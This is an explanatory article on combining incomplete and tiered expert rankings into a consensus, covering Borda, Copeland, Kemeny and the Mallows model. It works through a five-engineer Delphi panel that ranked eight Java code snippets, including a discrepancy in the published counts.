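# Combining incomplete and tiered expert rankings into a consensus ranking

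## What incomplete and tiered rankings are, and how rankings are combined

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same items into one, called the consensus ranking. The people who rank the items are called raters. Search engines that pool results from other engines use rank aggregation, as do compilers of university league tables, election officials, and expert panels that must produce a single list.

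Most of the theory assumes that each rater orders every item from best to worst with no ties, but expert panels rarely work that way. Experts skip items that are outside their specialty or that they don't have time to rank. They sort the rest into a few tiers because separating the fourth-best from the fifth-best feels like guesswork. These rankings are then combined, and people who use the result tend to treat it as the true order. Whether that is justified depends on how many items the experts skipped or left tied, and on how the combining rule handled those omissions and ties.

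### Kinds of ranking

A complete ranking of eight items, A to H, includes all of them, and a strict ranking has no ties. A rater who puts A and B on top, then C, D and E, then F, G and H, without ordering the items within each group, has given a coarse ranking with three tiers. A rater who reads only four items and orders them C, A, F, H has given an incomplete ranking. Many expert lists are both tiered and incomplete, such as one that places A and C above F and H and gives no judgement on the other four. Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025) point out in *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking problem* that completeness and ties are separate dimensions, so a ranking can be incomplete without having ties, or the reverse.

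Papers disagree about what "partial ranking" means. Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz (2016), in *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings*, use it for tiered rankings and use "incomplete ranking" for those that cover only a subset of the items. *A consensus set for the aggregation of partial rankings* (2025) likewise treats "partial ranking" as a synonym for a complete ranking with ties. But Amodio, D'Ambrosio and Siciliano (2014), in *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking*, use "partial ranking" for a list that covers only a subset, and their example is a rater who picks three favourites out of five. Sibony and colleagues classify nearly the same ballot, a short list of favourites with "the rest" below, as tiered. Someone who chooses a method because its title mentions partial rankings may therefore get one that cannot accept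 missing items. Here "partial" covers both kinds, "incomplete" means that the ranking covers only a subset, and "coarse" means that it is tiered.

A tie between two items is also ambiguous, because the rater may consider them equal or may not have tried to separate them. In *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) follow a tradition that treats a tie as genuine indifference, a "positive statement of agreement". When an expert sorts grant proposals into three piles, it is usually more plausible that the expert did not try to separate the proposals within each pile.

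### Compromise or estimate

People combine rankings either to reach a fair compromise or to find a correct order. Friends choosing a restaurant want a compromise between their tastes, and there is no fact about which restaurant is best. When a panel ranks eight pieces of code by reliability, there is a correct order, and each rater's list is evidence of it. Conitzer (2012) describes this second view in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, where a "correct" outcome exists and every vote is a noisy perception of it. The correct order that the consensus is meant to recover is called the ground truth.

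When a consensus ranking is meant as a compromise, a rater with unusual tastes should count as much as anyone else. When it is meant as an estimate of the correct ranking, raters should count only to the extent that their judgements tend to be right. A panel whose members all make the same mistake will produce an excellent compromise but a bad estimate.

A compromise can be checked against the raters' own lists, but an estimate has to be checked against the ground truth. Panels usually lack that truth, which is why they convene. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compare ways of ranking AI agents in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*. They can measure error directly in their synthetic experiments because they drew the true ranking themselves and generated the noisy data from it. Outside such simulations, people often use agreement among raters as a weak stand-in for accuracy.

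### One panel, four rules

Amodio and colleagues give a small example that is enough to show the main rules at work. Twenty-four raters each rank three items completely and without ties. Twelve of them order the items B, A, C. Five order them A, B, C, and seven order them C, B, A. The pairwise table counts how many raters put the row item above the column item:

| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
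| A | – | 5 | 17 |
| B | 19 | – | 17 |
| C | 7 | 7 | – |

A majority puts B above A, a majority puts B above C, and a majority puts A above C.

The simplest rule averages positions. Item A has 5 first places, 12 second places and 7 third places, so its positions sum to 50 and average 2.08. The Borda score gives an item one point for every item ranked below it, summed over the raters, so a higher score is better. The Copeland score uses only the majority result between each pair of items and counts how many each item wins.

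| Item | Rank total | Average rank | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 36 | 1.50 | 36 | 2 |
| A | 50 | 2.08 | 22 | 1 |
| C | 58 | 2.42 | 14 | 0 |

With complete strict rankings, average rank and Borda always order the items the same way. Each item's rank total and Borda score add up to 72 here (three items times 24 raters), so a lower rank total always means a higher Borda score. Borda scores are also the row sums of the pairwise table, so B's score is 19 + 17 = 36. The equivalence fails once raters leave items out, because an item ranked third is last in a list of three but ahead of five others in a list of eight.

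The Copeland rule ignores the size of each majority. B earns one point for beating A 19–5 and would earn the same for a 13–11 win. Wang and colleagues consider this the rule's main defect and address it by giving each item half a point when the split is close to even.

The fourth rule needs a measure of how far apart two rankings are. The Kemeny distance goes through every pair of items and adds 2 if the two rankings put the pair in opposite orders, 1 if one ranking ties the pair and the other orders it, and 0 if they agree. The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the raters' rankings. For the order B, A, C, five raters disagree about A and B, seven about B and C, and seven about A and C. That makes 19 disagreements at 2 points each, a total of 38. The other five strict orders do worse:

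| Order | Disagreements | Total Kemeny distance |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 19 | 38 |
| B, C, A | 29 | 58 |
| A, B, C | 33 | 66 |
| C, B, A | 39 | 78 |
| A, C, B | 43 | 86 |
| C, A, B | 53 | 106 |

*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) sets out a shortcut for counting an order's disagreements with the raters. Any order disagrees with at least the minority on each pair, here 5, 7 and 7 raters, so the total is at least 19. Each majority that the order overrides adds its margin to that total. For example, A, B, C overrides the 19–5 majority for B over A, which adds 14 and gives the 33 in the table. If the pairwise majorities line up into a single order, that order overrides none of them and is therefore a Kemeny consensus, a long-known property that *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) restates.

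All four rules return B, A, C for this panel, as one would hope when the majorities are large and consistent. They can give different results on a panel of five. Suppose three raters rank the items A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so Copeland and Kemeny put A first. Borda puts B first, because it gives A 6 points, B 7 and C 2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces this disagreement to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and finds good arguments on both sides. B is a good compromise because all five raters place it first or second, while two place A last. If the ranking is meant as an estimate, the choice depends on whether C's position shows how far apart B and A are. If the two raters who put C between B and A did so because they see a wide gap, their votes for B are stronger evidence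 than the three narrow votes for A, and Borda is right to give them more weight. If C's position isn't evidence about the gap, the only evidence is the 3–2 majority for A.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Pairwise majorities can fail to form a consistent ranking. Suppose one rater ranks three items A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Each rater is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle. Borda gives every item 3 points and Copeland gives every item 1, so both return a three-way tie. The Kemeny rule returns the raters' own three lists as equally good answers, each with 4 disagreements and a total distance of 8. Declaring all three items tied has a total distance of 9. When the majorities in a three-item cycle differ in size, the Kemeny consensus overrides the smallest.

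Arrow's theorem limits what any rule can do about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives four conditions: the rule handles any coherent set of rankings, it respects unanimity, it does not simply follow one rater, and its order of any two items depends only on how the raters order those two. Except in the simplest cases, no rule meets all four. Borda fails the last condition in the panel of five, where removing C from every list would move A from second place to first.

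Majority preferences cannot form a three-item cycle if each majority includes more than two thirds of the raters. Suppose more than two thirds put A above B, more than two thirds put B above C, and more than two thirds put C above A. Fewer than a third dissent from each claim, so the dissenters together cannot include everybody, and at least one rater must hold all three claims, which no ranking allows. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) builds on the classical fact that if, for each pair, more than two thirds of the raters rank the same item higher, the majorities form a single order and that order is the only Kemeny consensus.

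The guarantee doesn't hold for incomplete rankings, because the argument above assumes that the same raters compare every pair, and in thin panels they don't. If one rater compares only A and B, another only B and C, and a third only C and A, the results can form a cycle in which every majority is unanimous, since no rater had to be consistent across all three pairs.

### Why 2, 1 and 0

The Kemeny distance is the only measure that meets four requirements set by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell: it behaves like an ordinary distance, relabelling the items leaves it unchanged, a stretch of disagreement counts the same wherever it sits in two otherwise identical lists, and the smallest difference between two rankings is 1. It treats a tie as halfway between "A above B" and "B above A", at a distance of 1 from each. For strict rankings, each pair in opposite orders adds 2, so the Kemeny distance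 is twice the Kendall tau distance, the count of such pairs that much of the literature uses instead. Both distances then give the same consensus. Romano and colleagues warn that some published methods for tiered data penalize a tie against a strict order as much as two opposite orders, and so solve a different problem.

If the consensus must be strict, the halfway penalty means that a pair a rater left tied adds 1 to the total whichever way the consensus orders it, so the rater has no influence on that pair. This is right if the tie only meant that the rater did not separate the two items. If the consensus may contain ties, the rater's tie counts in favour of tying the pair there too.

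When all the raters give strict rankings, there is always a strict Kemeny consensus. Romano and colleagues show this by taking any tied group in a proposed consensus and ordering it one way, then in exact reverse. If one order is worse than the tie, the other is better by the same amount, so at least one of them is at least as good as the tie. The rule can therefore separate two items on a narrow majority. If 51 of 100 raters prefer A to B, ranking A first gives a total distance of 98 from the raters' rankings and a tie gives 100, so A is ranked above B. A related method that fits tiers to the pairwise proportions would tie the two items. The Kemeny ranking doesn't show whether raters split 51–49 on a pair or were unanimous.

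### How hard the consensus is to find

Finding the Kemeny consensus is NP-hard. Nobody knows a procedure that finds it for every panel in time polynomial in the number of items, and such a procedure would settle whether P equals NP, the central open question of theoretical computer science. The problem is easy with two raters, because either rater's own list is a Kemeny consensus, but it is already hard with three. Peters and Madarasi proved this independently in July 2026, resolving a question that had been open for 25 years. Madarasi also shows that even checking whether a proposed list is a Kemeny consensus is hard for three raters.

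NP-hardness describes how hard the worst cases become as the number of items grows, and it matters very little for a typical expert panel. Ten items have 3,628,800 strict orders, or 102,247,563 rankings if ties are allowed, and a computer can score all of them from the pairwise table. More sophisticated exact methods can handle many more items. Using an ordinary desktop computer, Romano and colleagues found the best strict ranking in each of 3,600 simulated problems with 10 to 50 items, in at most 26 seconds each. With ties allowed, a real data set of 170 items took 71 seconds and one of 351 items took 37 minutes. They stopped the exact search on a set of 1,173 items before it produced an answer.

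With hundreds of items, finding an exact consensus sometimes takes minutes and is sometimes infeasible, so practitioners use heuristics, which search quickly for a good ranking but don't guarantee the best one. Romano and colleagues' heuristic found the optimum for the 170-item set in under a second, but its ranking of the 351-item set had a total distance 22 points above the optimum. The heuristic's success depends on how much the raters agree as well as on the number of items. In simulations, it found the optimum 99% of the time with 50 items and fairly concordant raters, but only 7% of the time with 100 items and nearly random raters. Missing the optimum matters less when raters barely agree, because many rankings then have almost the same total distance, and a slightly lower total is weak evidence that a ranking is the true order.

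One reason Borda is still used is that it needs only addition and a sort. Wang and colleagues found that score-based rules of the Borda and Copeland type beat the usual heuristic for tiered consensus rankings when information was incomplete. They tested the rules on machine-learning systems that predict tiered orders, and the competing heuristic was an approximation, so the result is a reason to try simple rules but doesn't show that Kemeny is worse.

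### The Mallows model, and why Kemeny is an estimate

The Kemeny consensus is a compromise, the ranking closest overall to the raters' rankings. It is also an estimate of the true ranking if the raters' errors follow a particular model.

Condorcet proposed the account in 1785. Each rater looks at each pair of items and gets it right with the same probability p, which is above one half. If the resulting judgements form a circle, the rater throws them all away and starts again. A list that disagrees with the truth on d pairs then has a probability proportional to p multiplied by itself once for each correct pair, times 1 − p once for each of the d wrong ones, as *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) writes it. Dividing through by a constant gives the usual form of the Mallows model:

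probability of a list = φ^d / Z, where φ = (1 − p) / p

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At φ = 0 every rater reports the true order, and at φ = 1 all orders are equally likely. If raters are right two times in three, φ is 1/2. With three items, the true order then has probability 8/21, each of the two orders with one wrong pair has 4/21, each of the two with two wrong pairs has 2/21, and the exact reverse has 1/21.

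If the raters judge independently, the probability of all their lists together is the product of the individual probabilities, which is φ raised to the total number of disagreements, divided by Z once per rater. Since Z is the same whichever order is true and φ is below 1, the observed lists are most probable under the order with the fewest total disagreements. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore the Kemeny consensus. Condorcet solved the problem for two and three items. According to *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021), Peyton Young solved the general case almost two centuries later.

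The model also measures how firmly the panel supports the consensus list, which the list alone doesn't show. With φ at one half, every extra disagreement halves the likelihood. In the panel of 24, B, A, C had 19 disagreements and the runner-up had 29, so the experts' lists are 1,024 times as probable under B, A, C as under the runner-up. In the panel of five, A, B, C had 4 disagreements and B, A, C had 5, so the lists are only twice as probable under A, B, C. If all six orders were equally plausible beforehand, A, B, C then has a probability of about 55%.

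The algebra is sound, but the assumptions are strong. The derivation assumes that every rater has the same p and that every pair is equally easy, so the best and worst items are as likely to be swapped as two neighbours, at least before the circular draws are discarded. It also assumes that raters err independently, which may well be false for 24 people trained at the same school. The assumption of equal p is easy to relax in theory, though panels seldom know any rater's p. If each p is known, the same derivation gives a weighted Kemeny rule, in which a rater's disagreements count in proportion to the logarithm of p / (1 − p). A rater who gets 90% of pairs right then counts for about as much as five and a half raters who get 60% right.

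The aim of finding the truth does not by itself single out Kemeny either. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) recounts Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's results that Borda is the maximum-likelihood estimate under a different model of independent errors, and that Copeland is not under any such model. Conitzer shows that if errors need not be independent, every voting rule is the best estimate under some model, so that label no longer distinguishes between rules. The case for Kemeny as an estimate is therefore only as strong as the reason to believe that raters err pair by pair in roughly Condorcet's way. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that Kemeny belongs to both traditions, since it gives both the nearest ranking and the most likely truth by the same distance function.

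All of this holds for complete rankings without ties. Extending the Mallows model to experts' incomplete and tiered rankings requires further assumptions. In 2016, Sibony and colleagues knew of only one method for fitting it to incomplete rankings.

### What tiers and subsets each give up

Everything above relies on pairs of items, so a natural way to compare partial rankings is to count the pairs each one orders. Eight items make 28 pairs. A rater who sorts all eight into tiers of two, three and three orders 21 of them, leaving 1 pair unordered in the top tier and 3 in each of the others. A rater who strictly ranks only four of the eight orders 6 pairs, and one who sorts four items into two tiers of two orders 4.

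| What the rater does | Pairs ordered, of 28 | Strict orders of all eight still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks all eight strictly | 28 | 1 |
| Sorts all eight into tiers of 2, 3 and 3 | 21 | 72 |
| Ranks four strictly | 6 | 1,680 |
| Sorts four into tiers of 2 and 2 | 4 | 6,720 |

Omitting items loses far more information than leaving them unsorted within a tier. A rater giving a strict order would have to rank seven of the eight items to match the 21 pairs in the tiered list. The last column qualifies this comparison slightly, because some pairs follow from others. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. The three tiers reduce the 40,320 possible orders by a factor of 560, compared with a factor of 24 for the strict ranking of four items.

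The gaps also fall in different places. When raters pick their four items at random, the missing pairs are scattered, and other raters can fill them in, though slowly. With five such raters, each ordering 6 pairs, an average of about 8 of the 28 pairs will have no judgement from anyone. Tiers leave gaps where the raters agree. If all five put A and B in the top tier, none of the panel's 105 pairwise judgements helps decide whether A or B is best, and adding more raters who agree with them would not help.

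The main weakness of counting pairs is that it treats every judgement as equally good. If the rater who skims all eight items gets 70% of the 21 pairs right, that rater contributes about fifteen correct pairs and six wrong ones. If the rater who studies four items gets 95% of the 6 pairs right, that rater contributes almost six correct pairs and hardly any errors. Across a large panel with independent errors, the skimmers' mistakes tend to cancel, and their broader coverage outweighs their lower accuracy. On a panel of three, the six wrong pairs may end up in the consensus. The pairs that tiers leave open are probably also the hardest to get right, since they join items the rater found close, so the extra pairs in a strict ranking are likely to be the least accurate.

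The count also leaves out the effort of reading the items. A rater with four hours can spend half an hour on each of eight items and sort them, or an hour on each of four and rank them. How much the second half hour improves the judgement will depend on whether the item is, say, a page of code or a grant proposal.

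## Five engineers rank eight pieces of code: measuring disagreement

Software researchers often want to know how hard a piece of code is to understand. They can't observe understanding directly, so they use proxies, such as how long students take to answer a question about the code. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen of these proxies. There was no true order of difficulty to test them against, so they had five professional engineers rank eight short pieces of code, merged the rankings, and treated the result as the ground truth.

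Every expert ranked every item, so the only complication is that one expert used ties. The data set is small enough to work through by hand.

### The panel and its three rounds

Arvan and colleagues invited about 30 people from their professional networks. Six met the criteria, and five of them took part. The main criteria were three years of Java experience, a promotion to a more senior post and experience of mentoring. Four of the participants had 10 to 20 years of professional experience. The fifth had more than 20 and was a vice president of engineering.

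The eight snippets were self-contained Java methods of 18 to 22 lines, taken from popular open-source projects and shown without the comments that explained their purpose. Snippet 1 checks whether a project name is valid. Snippet 8 computes an angle from two coordinates and must handle several awkward special cases.

The experts followed the Delphi method, which grew out of work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features: people answer anonymously, they answer again after controlled feedback about the group, and the organisers compute the group's answer from the individual answers in the last round. The aim is to pool what people know without letting the most talkative or senior member decide.

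In the first round, each engineer described in writing what every snippet did and how hard it was to follow, then dragged the snippets into eight slots from easiest to hardest. Engineers could put several snippets in one slot to mark them as similarly difficult, and had to justify their rankings. In the second round they read anonymous summaries of the others' views, organised around the pairs on which they had disagreed, and ranked again. The third round was an anonymous discussion on a web forum, with the first author as moderator. Nobody had to agree, and the study ended with five different rankings:

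| Expert | Final ranking, easiest first (braces mark ties) |
|---|---|
| A | {1, 2}, 3, {4, 5}, {7, 8}, 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 5, 4, 7, 3, 8, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, 7, 8, 6 |
| D | 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, 7, 8, 6 |
| E | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 3, 6, 8 |

### The consensus

Arvan and colleagues merged the rankings by averaging positions. Tied snippets each get the average of the positions they occupy, so expert A's snippets 1 and 2 both get 1.5.

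| Snippet | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 28.5 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 35.5 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 39 | 7.8 |

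The consensus is 1, 2, {4, 5}, 3, 7, 8, 6. It is also the Kemeny consensus. The experts are unanimous on 21 of the 28 pairs, and for each of the other seven it is easy to find the cheapest choice, the one that adds least to the total Kemeny distance:

| Pair | How the experts ordered it | Cheapest choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 put 1 first, 1 tied them | 1 first | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 put 4 first, 2 put 5 first, 1 tied them | tie | 4 |
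| 4 and 3 | 4 put 4 first, 1 put 3 first | 4 first | 2 |
| 5 and 3 | 4 put 5 first, 1 put 3 first | 5 first | 2 |
| 3 and 7 | 3 put 3 first, 2 put 7 first | 3 first | 4 |
| 7 and 8 | 4 put 7 first, 1 tied them | 7 first | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 4 put 8 first, 1 put 6 first | 8 first | 2 |

No ranking can have a total disagreement below 16, the sum of these minimums. The average-rank consensus reaches 16 because the choices with the least disagreement for each pair can be combined into a single ranking. Each pair has only one such choice, so this is the only Kemeny consensus.

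The order of 3 and 7 is the weakest part of this list. Three experts rank 3 ahead of 7, and two rank 7 ahead of 3. Placing 3 ahead adds 4 to the total disagreement, while a tie would add 5.

### Agreement across the whole panel

Arvan and colleagues summarised the panel's agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. W is the spread of the snippets' rank totals divided by the largest possible spread, which occurs when the experts agree completely. If the experts ranked at random, the totals would all be near the middle.

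The snippets' rank totals average 22.5, and their squared distances from that average sum to 973.5. Five identical strict rankings would give 1,050, which the usual correction for expert A's three ties lowers to 1,042.5. Dividing 973.5 by 1,042.5 gives a W of 0.934, which matches the published figure. W was 0.74 after the first round and 0.85 after the second. It can be converted into the average Spearman correlation between two experts (the ordinary correlation of their rank numbers), which rose from about 0.67 to 0.81 and then 0.92.

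Most of the W of 0.93 comes from agreement about the two ends of the list. Snippets 1, 2, 6 and 8 supply 92% of the 973.5. If all five experts had agreed on the exact places of those four, and their orders of the middle four had cancelled out completely, W would still be about 0.88. A high W is therefore very weak evidence about whether snippet 3 is easier than snippet 7.

### Each expert's distance from the consensus, and what a tie means

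W measures agreement across the whole panel. Measuring how far each expert is from the consensus means comparing two rankings at a time, and the result then depends on how ties are treated. Two rankings can differ on a pair of items in two ways: they put the pair in opposite orders, or only one of them ties it.

| Expert | Reversed pairs | Pairs tied in one ranking only | Kemeny distance | Tau-x | Tau-b | Fagin's distance |
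|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 2 + 2p |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1 + p |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | p |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | p |
| E | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 2 + p |

Tau-x, which Emond and Mason introduced in 2002, rescales the Kemeny distance to run from −1 (exact reverse) to 1 (identical). The largest possible distance between two rankings of eight items is 56, so tau-x is 1 minus the distance divided by 28. Expert A's distance of 6 gives a tau-x of 0.79.

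Kendall's tau-b is older and much more widely used, and Arvan and colleagues chose it for their main analysis. *Phylogenetic Diversity Rankings in the Face of Extinctions* (2021), which compares rankings of species, gives the formula:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)]

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and T₂ is the number tied only in the second. For expert A and the consensus, C is 23, D is 2, T₁ is 2 and T₂ is 0, so tau-b is 21 / √(27 × 25), or 0.81.

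This formula leaves out any pair that both rankings tie. Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, explain the difference by how each coefficient treats a tie. Tau-b treats it as indifference and scores it zero, while tau-x treats it as a positive claim that the two items belong together, so two raters who tie the same pair agree as fully as two who order it the same way. Tau-b is also undefined when a rater ties every item, because comparing that ranking even with itself gives 0/0.

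Expert A and the consensus both tie snippets 4 and 5. If A had put 4 ahead of 5, tau-x would have dropped by 0.036 and tau-b by 0.016, and tau-b would have changed only because its denominator did. Failing to credit agreement on ties can be a serious problem when there are many of them. *Ties Matter* (2023) gives an example from the automatic metrics that score machine translation. One metric gets 1 pair of 15 wrong and another gets 6 wrong, yet the first scores about the same as the second or worse on the tau coefficients in use, because they give no credit for the ties it predicted correctly.

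Ronald Fagin and colleagues took a third approach in *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, prompted by databases in which sorting on a field with few distinct values leaves long runs of ties. One of their distances adds 1 for each pair the two rankings put in opposite orders and a penalty p, between 0 and 1, for each pair tied in only one ranking. The analyst chooses p based on how serious they consider the second kind of mismatch. At p = 1/2 the distance is half the Kemeny distance. At p = 1 a tie against an order counts as much as a reversal, and Nigam, Springael and Sörensen (2026) use this value in *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings*. At p = 0 a ranking that ties everything is at distance zero from every other ranking, which makes no sense for a measure of disagreement.

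Akbari and Escobedo (2023), in *Beyond kemeny rank aggregation*, point out that nobody had tried to guide the choice of p, although it can change the consensus. It does so here for snippets 4 and 5. Leaving them tied adds 4p to the total distance, because four experts ordered them. Ordering them either way adds 2 + p, for the two experts it contradicts and the one who tied them. The tie adds less only while p is below 2/3. Akbari and Escobedo suggest 3/4 as a robust value, since it gives the smallest average distance over the range from 1/2 to 1. On this panel, that value would rule out the tie but give no reason to prefer either order.

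The right reading of a tie depends on why the expert made it. The instructions in this study defined a shared slot as similar difficulty and asked for a justification, so expert A's ties are claims about the code. That favours tau-x and the Kemeny distance over tau-b. If A had been sorting quickly into piles, scoring the ties as zero would be more reasonable. The choice hardly matters for this panel, because all these measures place C and D closest to the consensus, then B, with A and E farthest away. Expert A scores worse than E only because of the extra tie, and the two are level at p = 0.

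### A discrepancy in the published counts

Arvan and colleagues also sorted the 28 pairs into three groups: agreements, where all experts give the same relation; soft agreements, where some experts tie the pair and the rest all order it the same way; and disagreements, where at least two experts order the pair in opposite ways. They counted 13 agreements, 2 soft agreements and 13 disagreements after the first round. The corresponding counts were 17, 1 and 10 after the second round, and 21, 3 and 4 after the third.

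The printed final rankings give 21 agreements, 2 soft agreements (pairs 1–2 and 7–8) and 5 disagreements (pairs 3–4, 3–5, 3–7, 4–5 and 6–8).

A single change to expert A's ranking accounts for the difference. If A had ranked the snippets {1, 2}, {3, 5}, 4, {7, 8}, 6, the pair 3–5 would become a soft agreement and the counts would be 21, 3 and 4. The same change reproduces the merged rankings in the paper's appendix, including the published consensus (1, 2, 5, 4, 3, 7, 8, 6). That consensus puts 5 before 4, while the printed rankings leave them tied. But the change would raise W to 0.94, and the published value of 0.9338 exactly matches the printed version. The paper thus seems to use two versions of A's ranking, and it doesn't contain enough information to tell which is correct.

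The damage is small. The highest correlation in the study is 0.86, which is the correlation for a strict order that reverses two of the 28 pairs in the consensus. If 4 and 5 were tied in the consensus, this correlation would be 0.84 or 0.91, depending on which of the two ranks higher in the students' results.

### Using the consensus as ground truth

The measures being tested came from 44 computer science undergraduates, who read the same eight snippets. For each snippet, the students described what it did, predicted its output for a given input, answered a question about its syntax, and rated its difficulty. Arvan and colleagues timed and marked the answers, which gave fourteen measures. They averaged each measure over the students, ranked the snippets by that average, and compared the ranking with the experts' consensus.

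| Measure | Tau-b with the consensus |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 |
| Time to predict the output, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to describe what the code does | 0.71 |
| Students' rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
| Students' rating of how hard the snippet was | 0.50 |
| Reading time before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
| Correctness on the syntax question | −0.37 |

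They conclude that timing students on output questions is a good substitute for expert judgement and that syntax questions are a bad one. The contrast between the top and bottom of this table is convincing, but the order near the top is much less certain. Each reversed pair changes the coefficient by 0.07, so 0.86 and 0.71 differ by only two pairs, and the experts themselves disagree about the order of five. Five of the fourteen correlations are statistically significant, but only the first would remain significant at the 0.05 level if each p-value were multiplied by fourteen, a strict correction for running that many tests.

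Because the experts did not fully agree, Arvan and colleagues merged the rankings in five ways. The first three methods use the longest rankings whose order is more or less undisputed, and leave out the other snippets.

| Rule for merging | Published result | Result from the printed rankings |
|---|---|---|
| All experts strictly agree on every pair | 4 rankings of 4 snippets | the same |
| No expert contradicts any pair | 6 rankings of 5 snippets | 4 rankings of 5 |
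| Experts contradict at most one pair | 14 rankings of 6 snippets | 8 rankings of 6 |
| Majority on each pair | 1 ranking of all 8 | 2 rankings of 7, since 4 and 5 are level |
| Average rank | 1 ranking of all 8 | the same, but with 4 and 5 tied |

The correlations changed with the merging rule, but the measures that did well or poorly under average rank did so under the other rules too. The pattern also held when Arvan and colleagues compared the students with each expert separately. The conclusions therefore don't depend on the merging rule, and the discrepancy over expert A is very unlikely to change them.

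These checks are not fully independent, because all five rules start from rankings by the same five people after the same discussion. The strictest rule also leaves rankings of only four snippets, with six pairs each, and these are an easy test for any measure because they were chosen for being undisputed.

### If the experts had only sorted the snippets into tiers

Suppose each expert had put two snippets in an easy tier, three in a middle tier and three in a hard tier. None of expert A's ties falls across a cut, so the tiers follow directly from the final rankings:

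| Expert | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 |
| B | 1, 2 | 4, 5, 7 | 3, 6, 8 |
| C | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 |
| D | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 |
| E | 1, 2 | 4, 5, 7 | 3, 6, 8 |

If the tiers are numbered 1 to 3 and averaged across the five engineers, snippets 1 and 2 get 1.0, snippets 4 and 5 get 2.0, snippet 3 gets 2.4, snippet 7 gets 2.6, and snippets 6 and 8 get 3.0. The merged order, with ties in braces, is {1, 2}, {4, 5}, 3, 7, {6, 8}. It ties two pairs that the consensus from the full rankings separates, 1 and 2 and also 8 and 6, but it doesn't reverse any pair.

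The result has five levels, although each expert used only three tiers and no single expert ranked snippet 4 above 3 and 3 above 7. The extra levels come from disagreement about which side of a cut between tiers an item belongs on. An item's average tier is 1, plus the share of raters who put it below the first cut, plus the share who put it below the second. Two of the five experts put snippet 3 in the hard tier and three put snippet 7 there, so 7 ranks as harder. If raters' errors are independent and of similar size, raters will put an item close to a cut on the wrong side more often than one farther away, so the share who put it on each side indicates its position.

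Items that every rater puts in the same tier stay tied, here 1 with 2 and 6 with 8, but moving the cuts between tiers can separate some of them. With tiers of three, three and two, the second cut falls between 7 and 8, which expert A tied. If 7 and 8 each get the average of the two tiers, 8 comes out just ahead of 6, and only the order of 1 and 2 is lost. But the order of 6 and 8 then depends entirely on expert A's tie.

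Averaging tiers can also reverse the order of two items when raters are less sure about one than the other. In the original tiers of two, three and three, suppose all five raters place item X fifth, while four place item Y third and one places it sixth. Four of the five find Y easier, and its average rank is 3.6, compared with 5 for X. But X is always in the middle tier and Y is once in the hard tier, so X has the easier average tier.

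The consensus also depends on the merging rule. If ties are allowed, the Kemeny consensus of these tiered rankings is {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8}, the same tiers that experts A, C and D gave. Experts B and E put 4 above 3, but the other three experts tied the two, which outweighs that preference. If the consensus has to be strict, it follows the five levels again, and the order within each tied pair is arbitrary.

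### Whether convergence shows accuracy

The engineers disagreed on 13 pairs before they saw each other's views and on four or five at the end. They may have corrected each other's mistakes or drifted towards the majority, and W would rise either way.

The best direct evidence comes from questions with known answers. In 1968 RAND ran ten experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who answered some 350 almanac-type questions in 14 groups of 11 to 30. Dalkey reports that anonymous feedback made the groups' answers more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate. How much people changed their answers depended on how far they were from the group's median and how far they were from the truth. The effect of the median looks like conformity and the effect of the truth looks like knowledge, and the two can move an answer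 in opposite directions when the median is wrong.

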